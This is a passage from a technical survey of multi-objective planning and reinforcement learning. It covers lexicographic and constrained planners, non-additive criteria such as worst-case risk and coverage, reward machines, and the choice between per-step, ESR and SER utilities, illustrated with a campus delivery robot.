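queries for d objectives. With ranges ten tolerances wide, that is 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

These guarantees require a reliable oracle. For policies that remember past rewards but don't randomise, finding a plan that beats a reference point is NP-hard, so Röpke and colleagues use reinforcement learning as an approximate oracle. If the oracle's later answer contradicts an earlier one, the method corrects its record. They tested the method with three learning algorithms on simulated problems. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades treasure against fuel, and some plans on the front are not the best under any weighting. Two of the three versions found the whole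 front in every run, while two methods based on weights missed plans by 5.2 and 28.6 points on average.

On Minecart, a mining problem designed so that weighted sums work well, the weight-based methods were slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of the new method. On a robot-arm problem with four objectives, the new method's error ranged from 2.84 to 15.02 depending on the learning algorithm it used, while the better of the two weight-based methods had an error of 8.5. The choice of learning algorithm can therefore matter more than the choice of multi-objective method. The new method also tends to need more training data because it learns only one policy at a time.

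### Tree search and learned networks

When there are too many states to update, a planner can look ahead from the current state. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures through simulation. In each round, it follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new state there, estimates the return from that state with a simulated run, and updates the values along the path back to the root. With one objective, each node stores an average return, and the search favours branches with high averages, adding a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

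With several objectives, a node can store a set of vectors, which the search updates with the same shifting, averaging, union and pruning as convex hull value iteration. Painter, Lacerda and Hawes did this in convex hull Monte Carlo tree search (2020). But a set has no single highest value, so the search needs something else to guide it, such as weights or a limit. Updating sets is also slow. In *Threshold UCT* (2024), Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues found that in small mazes, a search that stored sets averaged 324 simulations per decision, while one guided by a single number averaged 2,580 in the same time.

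Another way to avoid storing large sets is to train a neural network that takes the objectives' weights as input. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. For any weights, it produces a policy network that controls a robot. During training, the algorithm samples several weightings, including those that consider only one objective, and tests the resulting policies in many parallel simulations. It then adjusts the hypernetwork to increase each policy's weighted return.

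On five simulated robots, this method reached the same hypervolume 26 to 271 times as fast as an earlier hypernetwork method that ran on CPUs. Compared with another method that used GPUs, it was up to 19 times as fast, but slower on the simplest robot. On a simulated humanoid with six objectives, training took about two hours and eleven minutes. Two of the objectives were swinging the arms and keeping them rigid, and Janwani and colleagues found that policies that swung the arms walked faster and used energy more efficiently. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for any given weights, and because it trains on weighted sums, it can't find plans like (4, 4).

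### Ranking the objectives

Some users can say that safety comes before speed but not how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid a collision. For them, a planner can use lexicographic value iteration. It finds the best achievable value for the most important objective and, in each state, keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then optimises the second objective using only those actions, and continues down the list. On the campus, a planner that puts avoiding collisions first chooses the park loop, which has 1 collision per thousand deliveries but takes 22 minutes. Time and energy don't affect the choice because no other route is as safe.

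Strict priorities often have this problem because exact ties are rare when an objective is a continuous quantity such as risk, so the lower objectives seldom affect the choice. Slack addresses this by letting the planner give up a fixed amount of a higher objective. With a slack of two collisions per thousand deliveries, the footpath and the back lane qualify as well as the park loop. Both take 14 minutes, which is faster than the park loop, and the planner chooses the footpath because it uses less energy than the back lane. The designer has to be careful about where the slack applies, because small losses allowed at every step add up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total can be ten times the allowance for one step.

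### Priorities that depend on the context

One ranking of the objectives may not suit every part of a task. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) give the example of a car that should put pedestrian safety first in a city, travel time first on a highway, and avoiding uneven surfaces first in a construction zone. Their model, the contextual lexicographic Markov decision process, assigns every state to a context with its own ranking of the objectives and its own reward functions. The designer also ranks the contexts, so that if a stretch of road is both urban and under construction, the higher-ranked context applies.

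The planner first computes a separate policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere. In each state, it then takes the action chosen by the policy for that state's context. This can create loops. Suppose a warehouse robot should prioritize fast delivery in normal areas and not slipping in wet ones. The policy for normal areas sends it across a wet patch because that route is shortest. There, the policy for wet areas sends it back to the dry floor, where the first policy sends it forward again. Either policy alone would get the robot to its goal, but the combination keeps it moving back and forth forever.

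To detect loops, the planner gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state 0, then repeatedly updates each state's value from those of the states that follow it under the joined policy. Any state still at 0 has no path to the goal. The planner then finds the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict and recomputes the policies for that context and all contexts ranked below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If some states still can't reach the goal, it adds the next context up and tries again, continuing until every state can reach the goal or it has recomputed every context.

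Rustagi and colleagues prove that this procedure produces a conflict-free policy if one exists under the ranking of contexts. Their definition of a conflict covers only states from which the robot has no chance of reaching the goal, so a policy that usually fails but occasionally succeeds passes the check.

If the designer doesn't know which context applies in each state, the planner can infer it from expert demonstrations, though it still needs to know the contexts, their rankings and their reward functions. For each state in a demonstration, the planner compares the expert's action with the action that each context's policy would take, and treats the matching contexts as possible. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with the reward vectors, and selects the most probable context. For states that no expert visited, it starts by assuming all contexts are equally likely and relies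 on their policies and rewards. It breaks ties in favor of the higher-ranked context.

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with five versions of each and 100 trials. An underwater robot had to collect samples without damaging coral, a warehouse robot had to deliver packages, and a semi-autonomous taxi had to carry passengers. For the tests with inferred contexts, the planner received ten demonstrations by a simulated expert in each version. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached the goal.

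| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known contexts, loops repaired | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Known contexts, loops not repaired | 88.4 | 83 | 95.2 |
| Inferred contexts, loops repaired | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |
| Earlier lexicographic method, one context at a time | 39.2 | 28.3 | 88.7 |
| Neural network with varying weights | 62.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 |

Repairing the loops clearly helps when the contexts are known. Inferring the contexts is less reliable, and the taxi did much worse with inferred contexts than with the neural network. Rustagi and colleagues attribute this to errors in that inference and expect more demonstrations to help. Wrong contexts can also violate the assumption that a conflict-free policy exists.

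They also scored each method by its worst objective, scaled by the best achievable result, and their method scored highest when the contexts were known. This is an odd test for a lexicographic planner, which should sacrifice a lower-priority objective whenever a higher one requires it. A high score shows that the result was balanced, but doesn't show that the planner respected the ranking.

The study also included five trials with a small wheeled robot in an indoor mock-up of the warehouse. With known contexts and repaired loops, the robot scored 0.90 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for staying out of workers' way, where 1 is best. Without repair, it never reached the goal. This is one of the few results in this field from a physical machine, although the setting was small and controlled.

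### One objective within a limit on another

A user who can't rank her objectives may still be able to state a limit, such as an average of at most five collisions per thousand deliveries. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a planner maximises the average payoff while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold Δ. A common way to solve it is to charge for the cost at a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and look for the right price:

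minimise over λ ≥ 0 the maximum over policies of Payoff + λ(Δ − Cost)

For any fixed multiplier λ, the objective is a weighted sum, so an ordinary planner can find the best policy. The planner then adjusts the weight itself, raising λ if that policy exceeds the limit and lowering λ if it stays well below.

Suppose the campus robot minimizes travel time plus a penalty for each collision. At a penalty of 0.8 minutes per collision, the main road (10 minutes, 8 collisions) and the footpath (14 minutes, 3 collisions) tie. With a slightly lower penalty, the robot always takes the main road and breaks the limit of five collisions, while with a slightly higher one it always takes the footpath and is more cautious than necessary. The best solution is to take the main road for 40 per cent of deliveries and the footpath for the rest, which averages 5 collisions and 12.4 minutes. The penalty alone doesn't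 produce this mixture, so the planner has to construct it. But the operator can use the penalty to see that lowering her limit from five collisions to four would add 0.8 minutes to the average trip.

Kurečka and colleagues argue that this makes the multiplier a poor guide for tree search. Until the multiplier settles close to the right value, the search explores plans that are either too risky or too cautious and yields little information about the trade-offs in between. Their algorithm, Threshold UCT, instead stores a set of trade-offs between payoff and cost at every node. (UCT is the standard rule for balancing promising branches against rarely tried ones.) At each decision, it finds the plans whose costs are closest to the limit on either side and mixes them so that the average cost equals the limit.

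Suppose the planner in the bridge example minimizes time, with a limit of 10 watt-hours on average. The nearest plans use 9 and 11 watt-hours, so the planner gives each half the weight, for an average of 10 watt-hours and 7 minutes. Both plans begin with the bridge, so the robot crosses it first. The algorithm must then update the limit for the rest of the trip. If the path is clear, the new limit is 6 watt-hours, and the robot tosses a coin to choose between driving fast and driving slowly. If the path is crowded, the new limit is 10 watt-hours, and the robot drives fast. Including the 2 watt-hours for the bridge, the whole trip uses an average of 10 watt-hours.

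Subtracting the energy the robot has already used from its limit can cause it to exceed that limit. Suppose the operator allows an average of 7 watt-hours, which the robot can achieve only by driving slowly on either path. After the robot uses 2 watt-hours on the bridge, subtraction leaves 5 for whichever path it finds. On a clear path, it uses all 5, although it needs only 4. On a crowded path, it needs at least 6. If the two are equally likely, it averages at least 7.5 watt-hours for the whole trip. Kurečka and colleagues show that CC-POMCP, an earlier tree search based on a multiplier, can also break limits because its updates ignore differences between outcomes. They prove that if some policy respects the limit, Threshold UCT with enough simulations per decision exceeds it by at most a margin the user chooses, however small.

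The experiments compared Threshold UCT with CC-POMCP and with RAMCP, which considers cost only when choosing an action, not during the search. Two of the three tasks involved collecting gold in mazes with traps. In the third, a vehicle accepted maintenance requests in a simulation of Manhattan, with travel times based on real traffic data, and incurred a cost of 0.1 for each late arrival. Each configuration was run 300 times.

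On the large mazes with a non-zero limit, RAMCP stayed within the limit in at most half of the configurations, and Threshold UCT in 80 to 100 per cent. CC-POMCP was about as safe as Threshold UCT on these mazes, or safer, but collected less gold. In Manhattan, CC-POMCP stayed within the limit more often than Threshold UCT, but it refused almost all requests and earned as little as a tenth of the payoff. Threshold UCT's average cost was within the limit in about 74 per cent of the Manhattan configurations. It passed a statistical test in all of them, but the test allowed the average to exceed the limit by 0.05, or one extra late arrival every two runs. The 74 per cent figure matters more to an operator with a strict limit, although some of the failures in the remaining configurations may be due to chance.

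### What the designer needs to know beforehand

All these methods require a list of objectives and a way to measure each one. Beyond that, their requirements differ.

| Approach | What the designer must specify | What can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Convex coverage set | that the user will apply a weighted sum | the weights |
| Full Pareto front | that more of each objective is better, and any tolerance | the utility function |
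| Lexicographic order | the ranking and any slack | exchange rates between objectives |
| Contextual lexicographic order | a ranking for each context, a ranking of the contexts, and either a map of contexts or demonstrations | exchange rates between objectives |
| Limit on a cost | the main objective and the threshold | the price of the cost |

A ranking requires the fewest numbers, but it commits the user to accepting any loss on a lower objective for a gain on a higher one, except within the slack. A limit requires a number in units the user understands, such as collisions, but it doesn't reward the robot for being safer than the limit requires. Keeping the weights open avoids committing to a ranking or a limit in advance, but it takes more computation, and someone still has to choose later.

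## How are criteria that do not add up along a plan handled?

The planners in the previous section add up each objective step by step. Researchers on multi-objective search, who look for paths through a known map without chance events, usually do the same. For example, *Multi-Objective Search* (Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of a path as the sum of its edges' cost vectors. But a user may care about the most dangerous moment of a trip or the number of places a robot inspects, and neither is a sum over steps. A planner can often handle such criteria by storing more information about each unfinished plan, which takes extra computation.

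### Common non-additive criteria

| Criterion | Campus example | How a new step changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value | the highest collision risk at any junction | take the larger of the old value and the new one |
| Product of survival probabilities | the chance that a fragile parcel arrives intact | multiply by the chance of surviving the step |
| Distinct places covered | the number of fire hydrants the robot inspects | add one only if the hydrant is new |
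| Longest unbroken stretch | the longest distance without a phone signal | extend or reset the current stretch, then compare it with the record |
| Order of events | signing in at reception before entering a laboratory | depends on what happened earlier |

The product is the easiest of these to handle. If the parcel survives three kerbs with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, it arrives intact about 92 per cent of the time. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the planner can work with logarithms and use any standard method. This works only if the three hazards are independent.

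### When a better partial plan stops being better

An ordinary search saves time by discarding partial plans. If two partial routes reach the same junction and one dominates the other, the planner drops the dominated one. This is safe with additive criteria, because any continuation adds the same amounts to both routes. Computer scientists call this property optimal substructure, and planners depend on it heavily. Even with additive criteria, the Pareto front can grow exponentially with the number of places on the map, and Salzman and colleagues mention thousands of solutions for large road networks. A planner that couldn't discard partial routes would have to extend every one of them.

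Sobrinho (2002) proved that a generalised form of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, yields optimal paths if and only if adding the same stretch to two paths preserves their order. Sobrinho calls this property isotonicity.

A criterion that takes the worst value along a plan passes this test when used alone. If one route has a highest risk of 2 and another has 3, a further stretch with a risk of 5 makes them equal but can't reverse their order. Ties can still cause mistakes when a second criterion breaks them, as in an example from APNIC's *Routing on multiple optimality criteria* (2020). Suppose an internet router prefers the path with the greatest capacity, where a path's capacity is that of its lowest-capacity link, and chooses the shorter path if capacities are equal. From v to x, the router prefers a two-link path that carries 10 units to a direct link that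 carries 5. But if traffic must first reach v over a link that carries only 5 units, both routes carry 5, and the direct one is better because it is shorter. A router that had kept only the best path from v would miss it. A multi-objective planner would keep both paths from v, because one has more capacity and the other is shorter, so neither dominates.

Keeping the criteria separate isn't enough to handle coverage. Suppose two equally long routes reach the same junction, one passing hydrants 1, 2 and 3 and the other passing only hydrant 4. If the rest of the trip passes hydrants 1, 2 and 3, the first route covers three hydrants in total and the second covers four.

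*Generalizing Multi-Objective Search via Objective-Aggregation Functions* (Peer, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case, in which collision risk does not add up along a plan. A robot arm reaches for a milk carton in a crowded refrigerator without knowing exactly where the other items are. Around each item, the planner draws a series of nested regions, called shadows. The smallest shadow that the arm enters gives an upper bound on the chance of hitting that item. Only the closest approach counts, because the uncertainty is about where the item stands, and passing it again at the same distance adds no risk. Peer and colleagues assume that the risks from different items are independent, so the planner takes the worst value for each item and multiplies the chances of avoiding each one to get the chance of avoiding them all.

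Suppose two partial paths of equal length reach the same point, the first with a risk of 0.3 and the second with a risk of 0.2. Both continue along a stretch that passes very close to one item, with a risk of 0.9. The first path's earlier risk came from that same item, so its total is the larger of the two risks, 0.9. The second path's earlier risk came from a different item, so its total is 1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.2) = 0.92. The first path is now safer, but a planner that compared total risks at the shared point would already have discarded it.

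### Hidden objectives and solution objectives

To fix this, Peer and colleagues separate hidden objectives, which the planner tracks during the search, from solution objectives, which the user cares about. With 12 items in the refrigerator, there are 13 hidden objectives. Each item has one that records the highest risk from it so far, and the last records the length of the path. The two solution objectives are total risk and path length.

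An extension function updates the hidden objectives when the planner adds an edge to a path. For q items with risks c₁ to c_q and a path of length ℓ, an edge with risks c₁′ to c_q′ and length ℓ′ gives

(max(c₁, c₁′), …, max(c_q, c_q′), ℓ + ℓ′)

An aggregation function then turns the hidden objectives into the solution objectives:

(1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − c_q), ℓ)

A planner could search with all 13 hidden objectives as if the user cared about each one, and compute the total risks at the end. This gives the right answer, but the planner must keep every path that is slightly safer on a single item, even if it is far more dangerous overall. Peer and colleagues use this approach as their baseline. Their own method sorts unfinished paths by the solution objectives and tests for dominance in two places, using different numbers in each.

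First, the planner uses the hidden objectives to compare partial paths that end at the same point. In the example, the risks for the two items are (0.3, 0) on the first path and (0, 0.2) on the second. Neither path dominates the other, so the planner correctly keeps both.

The planner also compares each partial path with the complete paths already found, using the solution objectives. Suppose it has found a complete path of length 9 with risks (0.1, 0.15), or 0.235 in total. A partial path with risks (0.3, 0) already has a length of 10 and a total risk of 0.3. Neither value can decrease as the path continues, so the planner drops it. The baseline would keep it because its risk from the second item is lower. To discard such paths earlier, the planner adds a lower bound on the remaining distance to the partial path's length before comparing.

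The method requires both functions to be monotonically non-decreasing, so raising any input never lowers any output. As a result, if one partial path is at least as good as another on every hidden objective, it remains so when both are extended in the same way, and its total risk and length are at least as good too. The method can therefore safely discard the other path. Peer and colleagues prove that under this condition their method finds a Pareto front whenever the baseline would. Comparing partial paths with complete ones also requires that the solution objectives never improve as a path gets longer, since otherwise a poor partial path could improve later.

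An earlier paper, *An Axiomatic Approach to Robustness in Search Problems with Multiple Scenarios* (2012), also uses two tests. It deals with paths whose costs depend on which scenario occurs, and ranks them by a rule under which a good path may contain a bad partial path. Its algorithm drops a partial path if another path to the same place dominates it across the scenarios, or if a complete path is already better under the final rule. Peer and colleagues add a general method for many criteria that requires little change to existing search algorithms.

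To apply the recipe to coverage, Peer and colleagues give each point of interest a hidden value of one if the robot has seen it and zero otherwise, and their aggregation function counts the unseen points. That count falls when a hidden value rises, which violates their own condition. The planner should instead set the hidden value to one for unseen points and zero for seen ones. Because the number of unseen points falls as a path is extended, the planner must also credit a partial path with every point it might still see before comparing it with a complete path.

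### Long stretches of unpaved road

Tracking the longest unbroken stretch requires a different kind of hidden objective. For example, a driver may want a short route without long stretches of unpaved road. The planner tracks the length of the whole route, the longest unpaved stretch so far and the current unpaved stretch. The current stretch is the hidden objective, since the driver cares only about the other two. On an unpaved road, the planner adds the road's length to the current stretch and updates the longest stretch if the current one exceeds it. On a paved road, it resets the current stretch to zero.

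| Road added | Whole route (km) | Current unpaved stretch (km) | Longest unpaved stretch (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km unpaved | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 km unpaved | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 km paved | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 km unpaved | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The length of the current unpaved stretch affects which routes the planner can discard. Suppose two 10 km routes meet at a junction. The first has a longest unpaved stretch of 4 km but arrives on a paved road, so its current stretch is zero. The second has a longest unpaved stretch of 3 km, which continues up to the junction. The second route dominates the first on the driver's two criteria. But if the next 2 km are unpaved, the longest stretch stays at 4 km for the first route and grows to 5 km for the second. A planner that also compares current stretches therefore keeps both routes.

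Peer and colleagues describe the extension function here as monotonic only for the whole route and the longest stretch, because of the reset. However, when two partial routes are compared, the reset sets both current stretches to zero, so it doesn't reverse their order. It does break the expectation that hidden objectives never shrink as a route gets longer. This is a problem for the baseline, which treats the current stretch as an objective in its own right.

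### How much time aggregation saves

Peer and colleagues compared their method with the baseline on four simulated problems, using the same search algorithm for both. They also let the planner return an approximate Pareto front. For each point on the true front, the approximate front contains a solution within a factor of 1 + ε of that point on every objective.

| Problem | Uncertain obstacles | Test cases | Speed-up over the baseline |
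|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot on a flat map | 8 or 12 | 20 pairs of start and goal | up to 5,000 times |
| Arm with five links in a refrigerator | 12 | one task | at least 10 to 19 times |
| Surgical robot in the chest | 3 | one representative task | about 5 times |
| Car on paved and unpaved roads | none | 20 pairs of start and goal | 2 to 10 times |

For the point robot, each obstacle had 30 shadows and each search had a one-hour limit. Some baseline searches ran out of time, so the speed-up in those cases may be larger than measured. The advantage grew with the number of obstacles, as expected, since each obstacle adds an objective to the baseline's search. The arm's planner found the exact front in 152 seconds and an approximate one, with ε = 0.2, in 80 seconds. The baseline did not finish within its 1,500-second limit at any value of ε.

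The surgical robot moved through a model of the space between the lungs and the chest wall, built from a patient's scan. The planner treated the lung, the chest wall, and the heart with the diaphragm as three obstacles. The gain was smaller here, with only four hidden objectives, and computing the robot's shape took much of the running time. The roads came from a map of the foothills near Boulder, Colorado, and each start was at least 25 km from its goal. The speed-up was about 2 or 10 times, depending on the order in which the baseline sorted its three objectives.

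These figures measure what aggregation adds to a general algorithm, not how the method would compare with one designed for a single problem. The designers supplied every cost, including the road types and the probability distributions behind the shadows, so none of the planners had to learn a risk from data. If risks were learned, one overestimated value could determine the worst risk of a whole path.

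### Criteria that depend on the order of events

Some criteria depend on which events have happened rather than on a running total. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the reward machine for these criteria. It has a finite set of states, which represent stages of a task, and a list of events that the agent can detect. For each stage, it specifies which events lead to which next stage and what reward the agent receives.

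In their example, a robot has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" stage and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches a coffee station. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. Reaching the office earns a reward of one, but only in the "has coffee" stage. The reward for entering the office therefore depends on the past, so it isn't a Markov reward on the robot's location alone. It becomes one if the state also includes the stage, and any standard planner can then handle it.

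An agent that knows the machine can also learn faster by working out, after each step, what reward and next stage the same movement would have produced from every other stage. If it enters the office without coffee, it still learns how to get there when it has coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that standard tabular learning with these extra experiences converges to the best policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

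Another of their methods learns a separate policy for each transition between stages and may produce a suboptimal plan. For example, it goes to the nearest coffee station even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. This is the common error of assuming that the best partial plan is always part of the best complete plan.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't count how often a robot visits a place unless the designer sets a maximum in advance. The original machines also can't represent random rewards, because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to such rewards, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) covers learning and running the machines in noisy settings.

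### Turning a criterion into a sum

A reward machine adds memory to the state. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show that with enough memory, any function of the rewards in a finite run can be written as a sum of per-step rewards. As in Bowling and colleagues' construction, the new reward at each step is the change in the function's value since the previous step, and the state must hold enough of the past to calculate that change. For the highest risk on a route, the state needs only one extra number, the highest risk so far.

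| Junction | Risk per 1,000 trips | Highest risk so far | Charge for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The charges add up to 5, the highest risk. The memory has a fixed size whenever the agent can calculate the criterion from a fixed number of running quantities. A product requires one quantity, and an average requires two, a sum and a count. The Sharpe ratio, which investors use to divide the average return by its standard deviation, requires three. The same method works for a non-linear utility function over several objectives, where the memory is the reward vector accumulated so far. If no short summary exists, the agent can store all its past rewards, but the memory then grows with every step.

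Even a fixed memory multiplies the number of states, as elapsed time did for the delivery robot. If the robot must track which of 20 hydrants it has inspected, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations at each of 200 junctions, or about 210 million states. Peer and colleagues' hidden objectives are also a form of memory, but their planner doesn't have to solve every combination separately. It compares paths that reach the same place with different memories and keeps only those that no other path dominates.

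For coverage, an agent can also accept an approximate solution. Coverage has diminishing returns, since a new observation is worth less if the agent has already made similar ones. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) use this property in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm adjusts a policy to increase the new coverage each step adds. Under some assumptions about the environment, the result is within a constant factor of the best possible. *Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) notes that researchers have paid little attention to rewards with diminishing returns, although they arise in path planning and the design of experiments.

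An agent whose actions depend on its past rewards must keep observing those rewards, or estimate them with a reward model, after it is deployed. This is the central point of *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026).

Nägele and colleagues tested their method on a simulated lunar lander with a penalty for its highest speed. The method achieved a better trade-off between speed and the lander's other goals than an agent penalised for squared speed at every step. On historical stock-market data, optimising the Sharpe ratio directly raised it from 10.51 to 13.33 in the training years. The gain did not carry over to the test years, when the ratio was 0.51 with the new method and 0.53 with the old one. The researchers attribute this to overfitting.

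### Why chance makes memory more important

On a map without chance events, a planner can compare worst values without considering the past. With chance events, the best next action may depend on the worst value so far. Nägele and colleagues show this with an agent that receives two rewards and must maximize the expected value of the lower one. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with a probability of 0.9 and −2 otherwise. It should gamble only if the first reward was 1.

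If the first reward was 1, the agent should gamble, because the lower of the two rewards then averages 0.7 instead of 0. If the first reward was −1, the agent should take the certain option, which keeps the lower reward at −1, while gambling reduces its average to −1.1. An agent that remembers the first reward can make the right choice in both cases and averages −0.15. An agent without memory averages −0.2 if it always gambles and −0.5 if it always takes the certain option. An earlier planning method, which has no memory, chooses the certain option.

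*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the Bellman equation instead of enlarging the state. To find the highest risk along a plan, the planner works backwards, taking the larger of the next step's risk and the highest risk after it. To find an average, it tracks the sum and the number of the remaining rewards, then divides the sum by the number.

This is simpler, but random outcomes complicate it. Suppose two crossings each have a risk of 0 or 10, with equal probability and independently. Each averages 5, so the higher of the two averages is 5, but the higher of the two risks on a trip averages 7.5. A planner has to calculate the right one. Tang and colleagues warn that such differences can affect whether learning converges, and leave a full investigation to future work.

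They also tested their method on investments, where it achieved an average Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' approach. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.92 and 0.79, so the comparison is inconclusive. On a simulated lunar lander, maximising the worst reward led to a cautious descent. When the agent instead maximised the total reward minus its variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended, because landing brings a large reward and crashing a large penalty, and either one raises the variance.

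## Should a trade-off be judged at each step, over a whole run or on average?

A user who rejects a weighted sum has to choose a non-linear utility function and decide whether to apply it to the rewards of each step, to the totals of each run, or to the average totals over many runs. Both choices can change which plan is best.

### Common non-linear utilities

The table applies five common utilities to two plans from Kim and colleagues' example, with returns (9, 1) and (4, 4). Their other plan, (1, 9), scores the same as (9, 1) on all five.

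| Utility | Calculation | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the lower return | 1 | 4 | help whichever objective is worst off |
| Product | one return times the other | 9 | 16 | reward balance and overall gains |
| Generalised Gini | 0.7 × the lower return + 0.3 × the higher | 3.4 | 4 | favour the worst off to a chosen degree |
| Chebyshev distance (less is better) | the larger shortfall from an ideal point, here (9, 9) | 8 | 5 | come close to the ideal on every objective |
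| Strict floor | the sum, or 0 if either return is below 3 | 0 | 8 | guarantee a minimum on every objective |

All five favour (4, 4), which no weighted sum does, but they have different side effects. The minimum gives (4, 4) and (4, 100) the same score, so a planner that uses it gains nothing by improving an objective that is already ahead. The product rises with every gain, and rises most when the gain is on the lowest objective. Its ranking of plans also doesn't depend on the units, because switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every plan's product by 60. When the objectives stand for different people, economists call the product Nash social welfare.

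The generalised Gini sorts the returns and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest return. Equal weights make it an ordinary average, and putting all the weight on the lowest return makes it the minimum. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, (9, 1) scores 4.2 and ranks above (4, 4), which scores 4.

Some thresholds are softer than a strict floor. Malerba and Mannion, in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, use a utility that counts an objective only if it reaches its threshold. With a threshold of 3 for each objective, (9, 1) scores 9 and (4, 4) scores 8, so the outcome that misses a threshold scores higher. They also use a capped utility, which ignores anything above the threshold, and a target utility, which measures progress towards a chosen mix, such as three red items for every green one. They suggest users may find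 thresholds easier to set than weights. For example, a limit of zero car crashes is clearer than a weight of −1.5 per crash.

### Three places to apply the utility

Let **r**₁, **r**₂, **r**₃ and so on be the reward vectors of one run, and u the utility function. The three criteria are:

- per-step utility: the average over runs of u(**r**₁) + γu(**r**₂) + γ²u(**r**₃) + …
- expected scalarised return (ESR): the average over runs of u(**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …)
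- scalarised expected return (SER): u(the average over runs of **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …)

If u is a weighted sum, all three give the same number, because weighting, adding and averaging can happen in any order. If u is curved, the order can change the result. For example, the product of two averages usually differs from the average of the products.

This is why, with the product as the utility, an even mixture of (9, 1) and (1, 9) is best under SER while (4, 4) is best under ESR. SER is harder to optimise because the value of choosing (9, 1) more often depends on how often the agent already chooses (1, 9), so the planner has to set all the probabilities together. For example, if the agent chooses (9, 1) with probability p and (1, 9) otherwise, the product of the average returns is (1 + 8p)(9 − 8p), which is highest at p = ½. Under ESR, the planner can score each plan separately and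 pick the one with the highest score.

A small example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) distinguishes all three criteria. A taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three time intervals left. A ride within A or within neighbourhood B takes one interval, and so does driving empty between them. The utility is the number of rides in A multiplied by the number in B.

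| Policy | Rides in A and B | Per-step utility | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve A, then B | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to B and stay | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between A only and B only | (3, 0) or (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Per-step utility can't distinguish these policies, because no single interval contains rides in both places. The balanced shift scores higher under ESR, and the coin toss scores higher under SER. Peng and colleagues warn that a policy can be best under SER and still have an ESR of zero, as the coin toss does here. If the utility is concave, meaning its graph flattens as returns grow, a policy's ESR cannot exceed its SER.

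The right criterion depends on when the consequences occur. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give an example for each criterion. A company that edits thousands of videos a day cares about average power use, throughput and delay, so its trade-off should be judged on average (SER). A patient undergoes a treatment once and cares about her own outcome, so hers should be judged over the whole run (ESR). For a car that may hit things, the trade-off should be judged at each step, because the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of each impact and one violent crash can do more harm than many gentle bumps.

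Per-step utility is the easiest to plan for. Applying u to each reward vector gives a single reward, and any standard method can maximise its sum.

### Which criterion can express more?

Subramani and colleagues proved that SER can produce every ranking of policies that ESR can, and some that ESR can't. Suppose a user wants a robot to arrive by noon on at least half its trips and doesn't care how far it exceeds that. Under SER, her utility can jump from 0 to 1 when the average share of punctual trips reaches one half. Under ESR, she has to give a punctual trip a higher utility than a late one, so a robot that is punctual on 90 per cent of trips must outrank one that is punctual on 60 per cent.

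SER can match ESR only when the designer may add objectives, so this result doesn't contradict the three plans. With a fixed list of objectives, ESR can separate some plans that SER must rate the same. If a fourth plan returned (5, 5) every time, for example, SER would rate it the same as the coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9), while ESR could rate them differently. The proof uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, so a campus with 200 junctions and three directions at each would need 200 × 3 × 200 = 120,000 rewards.

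The theorem also allows any utility function, however erratic, and covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. Subramani and colleagues didn't assess how hard the resulting problems are to solve, so their ordering gives a designer little reason to prefer SER in practice. The axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem support ESR instead, because ESR averages utilities over runs and so always satisfies independence. The user who wants punctuality on half the trips violates independence, as did the operator with a limit on average collisions.

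### Why the agent needs to remember its rewards

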